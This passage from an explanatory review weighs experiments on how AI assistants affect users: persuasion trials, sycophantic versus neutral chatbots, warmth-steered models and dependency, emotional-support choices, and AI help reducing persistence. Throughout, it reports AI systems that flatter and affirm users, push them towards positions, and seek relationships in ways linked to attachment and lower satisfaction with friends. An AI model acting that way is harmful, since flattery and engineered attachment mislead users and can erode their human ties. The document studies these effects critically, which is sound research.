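Smaller experiments on tailoring give mixed results. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Participants first read a recommendation from experts, then talked to an assistant that argued against it, using the same arguments for everyone. The assistant either built its explanations around the participant's work or hobbies, used a warm tone with praise and emojis, did both, or did neither. The plain version was the most persuasive. Tailoring or warmth alone made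 the assistant less persuasive, but the two together were about as persuasive as the plain version. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised larger donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse in both.

So tailoring adds little to the persuasiveness of a single argument. This is limited evidence about the woman's assistant, because a starting opinion and nine personal details reveal much less about a person than months of daily conversation. Tailoring could also make users feel more comforted without making arguments more convincing.

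### Opinions, signatures and donations

An AI system's effect on people's opinions does not reliably predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, involving 14,779 people, in which models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

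The researchers checked whether the versions that moved opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though with so few points to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

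*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

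In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that AI can change a choice, though a small one. A donor might give 21 pence more without changing her view of how generous people should be.

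### Why single conversations do not add up

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on their giving.

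Multiplying a ten-point effect by the number of conversations someone has in a year does not give their combined effect. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives a month. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a day and the same rate of fading, it would approach about 330 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, but an experiment with one conversation cannot show how much less.

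The effect does not fade at a constant rate either. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found about 14%, though with different models and issues. A small part of a changed opinion seems to last much longer than the rest.

The models in these experiments always pushed towards one position. An ordinary assistant has no assigned position on the woman's friends, so its influence in one conversation may cancel out its influence in another. But if its training favours agreement, it may keep pushing her in the direction she already leans.

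A change in a user's standards may not fade as a change in opinion does, because daily use can keep reinforcing it. The effect that remains ten months after a single argument, with no further argument in between, is therefore weak evidence of how long a change in standards would last.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects last or build up over repeated conversations. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) have released data in *Talk2AI* that could help answer this for opinions. They had 770 Italian adults discuss one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants reported how far their opinion had changed, how firmly they held their original view, and how much of a hypothetical €100 they would give to a charity. These questions do not cover what participants had come to expect of a conversation.

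### When exposure shapes the next request

Outside experiments, people choose their own conversations. Media researchers describe a reinforcing spiral, in which people select content that fits their interests and views, and that content changes the interests and views that guide their next selection. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. In its example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges her distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so no single reply looks harmful. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may learn which explanations she accepts and offer more of them, until she finds the alternatives harder to consider. The paper presents this as a possibility to test, not as an observed effect.

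The loop could be tighter with an assistant than with a social media feed. A feed mostly picks from existing posts, while an assistant can write a new reply to the objection a user has just made. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), another theoretical paper, argues that the chatbot a user responds to at her 500th interaction is different from the one at her tenth, partly because of what she has told it.

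A spiral can look just like good service from the outside. Suppose the woman wants 60% of her replies to be soothing and 40% to be candid. The assistant always makes the soothing share 5 percentage points higher than she currently wants, and each week her taste moves a fifth of the way towards what she gets. The soothing share she wants then rises by 1 point a week and reaches 70% after ten weeks, even though the assistant is never more than 5 points away from what she wants. Her taste would stay at 60% if it did not respond to exposure, or if the assistant supplied exactly what she wanted. In this version, a spiral therefore requires both a user who adapts and a system that supplies more soothing replies than she wants.

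Her chat history cannot show which of these happened. Increasingly soothing conversations might mean that her taste was changing, or that the assistant was learning a taste she had all along. An experiment could randomly assign users to an assistant with the lean or one without it, then after some weeks switch everyone to the same assistant with no memory. If the first assistant had only served stable preferences, both groups should then ask for the same things. If the group that had the lean still asked for more soothing, exposure had shaped their requests, though habit could explain part of the difference.

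### The longer record from social media

Feeds and recommender systems adapted to their users long before chat assistants existed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research going back to 2003 on how personalised systems can shape people's preferences as well as adapt to them.

Time spent is a poor measure of taste, because someone may linger over a quarrel she would rather not have seen. Researchers can study this mismatch by comparing a feed ranked by engagement with one ranked by what users say they want. If the feeds differ, people are giving their attention to things they don't endorse. But that gap could exist on a user's first day and never change. To show that ranking had changed tastes, researchers would have to assign people to different feeds for a while and then have both groups judge the same posts.

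Li and colleagues review older findings on behaviour and well-being. In one study, social media users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again, and also adapted to the norms of their networks. The study measured what people posted, so they may not have felt angrier. In another study, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. An average close to zero can therefore hide differences between users, and this could also be true of AI assistants.

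### Five days of relationship advice

The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer to the woman's situation. For five days, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationship topics, such as setting boundaries, with an AI assistant. The assistant remembered nothing between sessions for one group, received summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third.

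Participants in all three groups felt closer to the assistant over the five days and rated it as more competent and more useful. Tailoring had no detectable effect on these trends. (Memory of earlier chats also had mostly null effects in a four-week companionship trial.) Rising ratings are the opposite of what the simple rule predicts for replies of constant quality. Participants may have learned to ask better questions, or adaptation may be too slow to show up in five days. Either way, the result is evidence against adaptation being as fast as in the worked example.

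Participants whose assistant had no memory or had summaries of earlier chats also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose assistant had a questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a profile seems more like a machine and so replaces human advisers less easily, but they did not test this explanation.

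A drop in comfort might mean that participants' standards had changed, so that a friend's help now seemed poor compared with the assistant's. It could also mean that they had come to expect friends to judge them, which would be a change in belief rather than in standards. Because every group talked to an AI, it is also possible that five days of dwelling on difficult relationships would have caused the same drop without the AI.

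Randomised experiments have shown that a short conversation with AI can change people's beliefs and real actions. They have not shown whether it also changes users' standards, because neither the persuasion experiments nor the five-day study had people judge the same thing, such as a recorded reply from a friend, before and after several weeks of using an assistant.

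## Relief and the standard for human support

Several recent trials come close to testing how the woman would rate her friend after some weeks with the assistant. They are relevant to a three-step sequence that some researchers now propose. First, an AI system gives quick, affirming comfort. The user then comes to expect that people will understand her without much effort on her part. Finally, support from friends and family, which does take effort, feels slow or insufficient. Only the second and third steps involve a change of reference point.

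### What an affirming AI supplies

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) test the sequence most fully in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance. All participants who talked to an AI used the same version of GPT-4o, but its instructions varied. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to agree with users, the researchers added a second step that removed any remaining validation from each neutral reply. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of affirmation from the effect of talking to an AI at all.

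In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important four kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version and rated the support they got. The table gives both results as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

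| Kind of support | More important from a close person than from AI | Rated higher from sycophantic than from neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People look to friends and family mainly for care and validation, and the affirming version gave more of both, though its advice was no more informative. But the right-hand column compares two AI systems, so it does not show that either matched a friend.

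People also tend to pick the sycophantic version when given a choice. In the fifth study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

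How comforting a reply is also depends on who receives it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people recall an emotional experience and choose whether to tell it to a chatbot or a stranger who was also taking part in the study. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so only some people got the partner they had chosen. Chatbots and strangers had the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. After five minutes of texting, people who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people who had talked to a stranger did. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who had talked to a stranger, but generally didn't rate the conversation higher in other ways. A language model rated the AI's replies as similarly empathetic whether or not the user had chosen the AI,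 so the difference probably came from the users.

In many earlier studies, people rated short messages of sympathy from AI above those from humans. Shi and colleagues' result suggests that this advantage comes mostly from people who already wanted to talk to an AI.

### The expected effort of being understood

Ibrahim and colleagues' third study addresses the second step of the sequence. Each of 592 participants named the friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to, then discussed their problem with one of the two AI versions. Afterward, they described how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18, p = 0.03) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26, p = 0.002). Both effects were slightly larger for friends and relatives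 than for romantic partners.

An effect of 0.18 is small. If we draw one person at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic version will expect more effort about 55% of the time. The p-value of 0.03 is also fairly weak evidence against chance.

It is not clear that a reference point moved. Nobody in this study went on to have the conversation with their friend, so participants may only have formed a new belief about the friend ("she won't get it as quickly"). They may also have felt they had little left to say, which would make explaining everything again seem like more work. And the contrast with the conversation they had just finished might have worn off by the evening.

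Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This explanation is weaker because both groups answered the same questions and did not know which version they had. It would hold only if the heavy affirmation itself revealed the study's purpose.

### Three weeks of affirmation

The fourth study is the most important for the whole sequence. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 adults, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose from topics about something possibly unwise that they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

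The sycophantic group reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03) and felt about equally well understood by them (d = −0.08, not significant). The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this difference was only 0.13 points.

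This is roughly what a raised reference point would produce, with friends as available and understanding as before but time with them less satisfying. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, but the degree to which people felt understood by the AI, taken on its own, did not explain it. That analysis is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers randomised the AI and not the gap. Someone who was already annoyed with her friends might report both less satisfaction and a narrower gap.

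Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, and the reported effect compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral AI. Sycophancy may have lowered satisfaction, or three weeks of hearing several sides of a question may have raised it in the neutral group. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so its data cannot show how satisfaction changed from week to week.

Novelty is the easiest of several alternative explanations to set aside. Participants felt more understood by the affirming AI as the weeks went on, and this feeling rose faster than in the neutral group. If the AI's appeal had come only from novelty, it should have faded.

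Random assignment means that the two groups had equally good friends on average, so poor friends alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. Comparison with the AI may still have shown participants, accurately, that their friends are poor listeners. But if that comparison makes someone less satisfied with a friend who has not changed, that person's reference point has moved, even if the comparison is fair.

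The researchers worried that an AI that always takes the user's side might leave users with a worse opinion of the people they complain about. They tested this with 1,099 further participants. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made participants blame the other person more or made them worse at seeing that person's side. These effects might still appear after twelve conversations.

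A harder objection is that acting on the advice may have made users' friendships worse. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on it. Someone who followed such advice and refused to help a friend may have had a worse time with that friend the following week. Her lower satisfaction would then accurately reflect a worse friendship, without any change in her standard. Having both groups rate the same recorded conversation between strangers would help distinguish a change in standards from a change in the friendships themselves.

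The weekly surveys may also have contributed, because they had participants compare the AI with friends and family. The woman might never make that comparison on her own. The effect in ordinary life could therefore be smaller, or it could be larger because people use assistants for far longer than three weeks.

### How fast the warmth wears off

Affirming someone's opinions is one way for an AI to be comforting. Another is to act like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this second kind of warmth in measured doses. They did so by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes on the way to each word:

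h′ = h + λv

Here h represents the activations at one layer of the model, v is a fixed "steering vector", and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user, and the other was cool and formal. They then searched for the direction that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second kind more likely when subtracted. They used this vector to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, ranging from λ = −1 (coldest) to λ = +1 (warmest).

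Steering has an advantage over written instructions, because participants can't easily change the model's style by asking. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on instructions moved by about four. But steering also raised sycophancy steeply along with warmth, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

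In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and returned about a month later. The researchers drew both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so differences in the results may partly reflect who joined each study.

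At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Boredom with the study would have lowered both ratings, and fading novelty explains only the warm versions' decline. The gap in helpfulness ratings did not change, so people were not simply revising their opinion of the AI as a whole.

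Adaptation predicts both trends. Under the simple rule, a warm reply starts above the user's reference point and a cold one below it, and both come to feel normal. The figures also allow a rough estimate of the speed, though Kirk and colleagues do not make this calculation. If the advantage shrinks by 62% over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, then (1 − a)¹⁹ = 0.38 and a is about 0.05, a quarter of the 0.2 in the worked example. At that speed, ten sessions with the assistant would raise the woman's reference point from 4 to about 5.6, and her friend would register as −0.6 instead of −2.57. After twenty sessions, the friend would register as about −1.6. These numbers give only a sense of scale, because the rate comes from how engaging people find an AI and is applied here to how comforting they find a friend.

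The two large trials differ on one result, which is whether users felt more or less understood by the AI over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week across all versions of the AI, and faster with the warm ones, while in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial it rose. This may be because users enjoy being agreed with for longer than they enjoy a machine's claims to a life and feelings of its own, but the trials also used different models, topics and questions. These results don't justify a general claim that comfort from AI wears off or that it lasts.

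Kirk and colleagues also used a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness, which should have worsened if human company had come to seem much less appealing. The warm versions had no discernible effect on this measure compared with the cold ones (0.04 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). This is good evidence against large damage within a month, but weaker evidence against a small change in what people expect of a friend, since someone can enjoy her friends' company slightly less without seeing them less often or feeling lonely.

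### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together but can diverge, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by participants' ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting by asking participants each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

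This "separation distress" was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It grew by an average of about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end of the month, intentions to seek AI companionship in future were also 5.8 points higher among participants with warm versions. A single session had no such effect a month later.

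Sadness is only a rough measure of wanting, since some participants may have been sad that an enjoyable, paid study was ending, though that would not explain why sadness varied with how warm the AI was. To measure behavior as well as self-report, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so those who stayed spent extra time without earning more. About 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but this comparison was not randomized. Warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version.

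The researchers then estimated for each participant whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency, but this figure is not a rate of addiction. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would fall into this group by chance, more than the 23% who did. The classification also counts only the direction of each trend, so it includes someone with a tiny drop in liking and a tiny rise in sadness as well as someone in real trouble.

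The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm. It is one divided by the difference in risk, which here was a little over 4 percentage points. The number was 11 when people who talked about emotional matters with a warm version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. Whether the pattern is a harm depends on what happens after the four weeks the trial covered.

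The pattern fits the earlier worked example, in which the woman's ratings of the assistant fell while its lead over her friend grew. Habit could also explain the pattern, since a person can miss a daily routine she no longer enjoys.

Attachment did not always increase with warmth. Most of these effects were strongest with the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) and weaker with the warmest, which people may have found excessive. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was at a level equivalent to a λ of about 0.28.

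Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants could tell whether the AI remembered them, rating its memory 83.6 on average when it did and 33.0 when it didn't. But memory had no effect on their wellbeing or on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, though it did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool. Memory may have added little because a warm manner already feels personal. Even people whose AI remembered nothing rated the warm versions as considerably more personalised than the cold ones.

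The researchers detected no lasting benefit from any of this. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but the difference shrank over the month, and warmth had no effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. On this measure, people who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who debated policy. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy group improved and the emotional group did not change, but differences in who joined each study may also explain this.

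### Whom people turn to next

A change in a user's standard may affect whom she confides in, which is easier to observe than the standard itself. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, participants with a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). It narrowed early and then stayed narrow, which fits participants discovering what the AI offers at least as well as it fits slow adaptation. The study did not follow participants after the conversations stopped, so it is unknown whether the gap widened again.

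After the five-minute conversation, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose for the next emotional experience. Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that exposure to AI support increases willingness to choose it again, but most of the difference came from people who became more willing to choose a human after talking to one. Among those assigned to a stranger, the share choosing the AI fell from 62.2% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. Among those assigned to the AI, 67.7% had already chosen it beforehand, so their preference barely changed overall.

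The conversation especially changed how judgemental participants thought strangers were. Beforehand, they expected human listeners to be much more judgemental than an AI. After talking to a stranger for five minutes, they rated the listener as far less judgemental than they had feared (d = 1.02). The results may make human listeners look slightly better than they were, because the analysis excluded many more human conversations than AI ones for dropouts, technical problems or very short exchanges. People who had wanted a human also got less emotional support from the stranger than they had expected. Even so, people seem to be drawn to AI partly because they overestimate how much other people will judge them.

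Longer exposure to AI appears to shift people's preferences when the conversations are personal. The evidence comes from a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results. Shi and colleagues use the same 981 participants for their last study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, and to either typing or talking with one of two voices. Before and after the trial, they answered separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

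| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups started from different levels, but the difference between personal and non-personal topics remained when Shi and colleagues adjusted for earlier preferences. Familiarity with ChatGPT alone can't explain this difference, since the non-personal group used it for just as many weeks. Demand effects are harder to rule out, because people whom researchers have asked to confide in an AI every day for a month may conclude that this is normal and say so. Participants were also answering about a hypothetical choice, and nobody checked whom they actually called. After a month of personal conversations, 72% said they would still choose a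 human.

The trial's better-known results concern loneliness. OpenAI presents the trial as a way to learn how types of use and features such as voice and personality affect people. Fang and colleagues first reported that voice users did better than text users, but only after adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, which the voices affected. In a revised version, they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes.

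In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which describes the trial, reports the clearest changes in the tenths of participants who used it most. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that heavy use was the cause, though it gets quoted as if it did. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps, but someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The result is also weaker because only 981 of 2,539 recruits remained in the analysis.

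Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users of ChatGPT in ordinary life, using automated classifiers to detect emotional content in their conversations. For most users, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or declined, but for a small minority it rose steadily. If comfort from AI regularly made people need more of it, this rise would probably be more common. However, the classifiers analyzed only what users and ChatGPT wrote, so they could not measure what users expected of their friends.

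### People with few alternatives

The woman has a friend to ring, but many people who confide in an AI at two in the morning have no such friend, or only friends who are asleep. For someone who would otherwise have no support, getting some may matter much more than becoming less satisfied with human support. Shi and colleagues stress that frequent users of AI for emotional support often lack access to people, and that fear of judgement keeps others from talking to people they know.

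In trials with adolescents and young adults, chatbots have on average brought small to moderate reductions in distress. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, and one in which they may have helped prevent suicide. Kirk and colleagues apply their null result only to general-purpose AI, not to systems built for therapy. Shi and colleagues' experiments may be the most relevant, because they compared AI with another source of support rather than with no support. Among people who wanted an AI, talking to one for five minutes was better than spending the same time with a well-meaning stranger.

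Support that feels better for five minutes may help less over several weeks. Ruo-Ning Li and co-authors compared daily contact with a highly supportive chatbot and daily contact with a random human peer. The stranger helped more with loneliness, according to the headline of beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A lonely person with access to both might prefer the chatbot but gain more from the stranger. One explanation is that a stranger can become a friend. Another is that people who always have comfort available have less reason to look for company.

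None of the large trials recruited people for their lack of support, so they provide little evidence about how isolated users fare. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether sycophantic AI had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks and found no sign that it did. This is mildly reassuring about the risk to isolated people, but such checks need much larger samples than the main comparison does.

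A raised standard would also affect isolated people, but later, because they have no friends to judge by it yet. The effect would come when an isolated user meets someone who might become a friend, such as a colleague who is at first slow to understand her and occupied with his own troubles. If months with an assistant have raised what she expects of a first conversation, she may not seek a second one with him. To test this, researchers would need to follow isolated users until they had a new acquaintance to judge, and compare them with equally isolated people who had used a less affirming assistant or none.

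## Difficulty and the effort a task seems to need

The woman's letter, like the call to her friend, was no worse than last year's, yet it seemed to need more effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest how this might happen in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. When an AI system routinely finishes tasks in seconds, people's sense of how long a task should take may shift. Unaided work then seems to take more effort, even if it takes no longer than before. People become more inclined to hand over the next task, which shifts the standard further. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing part of a mental task to a tool.

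The simple rule from the worked example can describe this loop. Suppose a letter takes the woman 20 minutes to write herself and 4 minutes with the assistant, and that she starts out treating 20 minutes as normal. If a = 0.2, ten letters with the assistant bring her reference point down to 5.7 minutes, and her own letter then seems 14 minutes too long. If a = 0.05, the rate suggested by Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold assistants, it falls only to 13.6, and the letter seems 6 minutes too long. If she wrote every second letter herself, her standard would hover around 12 minutes at either rate. But someone who finds her own letters tedious will write fewer of them, and then nothing pulls her standard back up. (These numbers are invented, like those for comfort.)

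Liu and colleagues propose a second mechanism. People find out what they are capable of by struggling with problems, and someone who always has help misses this. She may then give up on a problem she could have solved because she is mistaken about her own ability, not because her standard has changed.

Both mechanisms appear in the paper's conclusion as possible explanations of its results. The experiments measured how many problems people solved and how many they skipped, but not anyone's reference point.

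### Three experiments on giving up

The experiments involved 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. In each one, the researchers randomly assigned people to work through a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a side panel. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone the same three problems to solve without help. The assistant already had each practice problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. People could skip any problem. They knew that their pay did not depend on correct answers and that wrong answers carried no penalty.

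| Experiment | Practice problems | People analysed | Share solved without AI (AI group, control group) | Share skipped (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 12 | 305 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| 2, fractions | 11 | 585 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3, reading comprehension | 5 | 168 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.08, 0.01 |

The first experiment has the largest gap in problems solved and the weakest design. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. They also excluded people who failed a simple attention check. But people in the AI group could pass the practice test by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the experiment partly compared a control group without its weakest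 members with an AI group that still had them.

By a rough calculation, excluding the same share of the AI group as of the control group would have removed about 44 more people. In the extreme case that those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75% of them, as many as the control group did. The true distortion is probably smaller, since some of the 44 would have solved at least one problem. Still, Experiment 1 alone cannot show that the AI did any harm.

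Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in Experiment 2. Everyone first attempted three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got none right. This removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). It also remained among people who had solved all three easy problems.

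The difference in skipping was less robust. In Experiment 2 it was about 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.24). This doesn't rule out an effect, because reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,570 people per group, and the experiment had about 290. Still, the larger and better designed of the two fraction experiments provides little evidence that AI made people give up more.

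Experiment 3 provides more evidence, with a significant difference in skipping (p = 0.008), though few questions were skipped. The AI group's skip rate of 0.08, across 85 people with three questions each, is about 20 skipped questions, compared with two or three in the control group. The count included any answer given within five seconds, too fast to have read the text. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to match the size of the control group, the AI group's skip rate fell to 0.06 and the difference remained significant.

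Skipping is also a crude measure of persistence, because a person who struggles for three minutes and then skips is rated less persistent than one who types a random fraction.

### Answers and hints

After Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant. Those who had asked for answers did worst on the final problems.

| Main use of the AI | People | Share solved without AI | Share skipped |
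|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Did not use it | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The results don't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. People chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues say that the differences between these groups are not necessarily causal. The 37 non-users practised without help, just as the control group did, yet solved 89% of the final problems while the control group solved 77%. Having an assistant and not using it is unlikely to have improved their scores, so the non-users were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested.

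The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of similar skill and motivation. But hardly anyone skipped those problems (about 2% even among people who later asked for answers), so researchers could learn little from them about who would give up on a harder one. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints or one that gives answers.

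### Asking people how hard it felt

If instant answers make unaided work feel harder, people who have just used AI should report more effort on a test without it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. Some practised without AI, some with an AI assistant, and the rest with an assistant and measures meant to discourage them from asking for answers. After the practice and again after the test, participants rated the mental effort the problems had required on a nine-point scale.

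| | No AI during practice | AI during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Effort reported for the practice | 7.63 | 7.55 |
| Effort reported for the unaided test | 7.57 | 7.77 |
| Share of test problems solved | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The people who had practised with AI reported 0.20 points more effort on the test. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the result is far from significant (p = 0.79). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 points less effort to 0.68 points more, so the study does not rule out a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. Average ratings were close to the top of the scale in both groups, which made any difference harder to detect.

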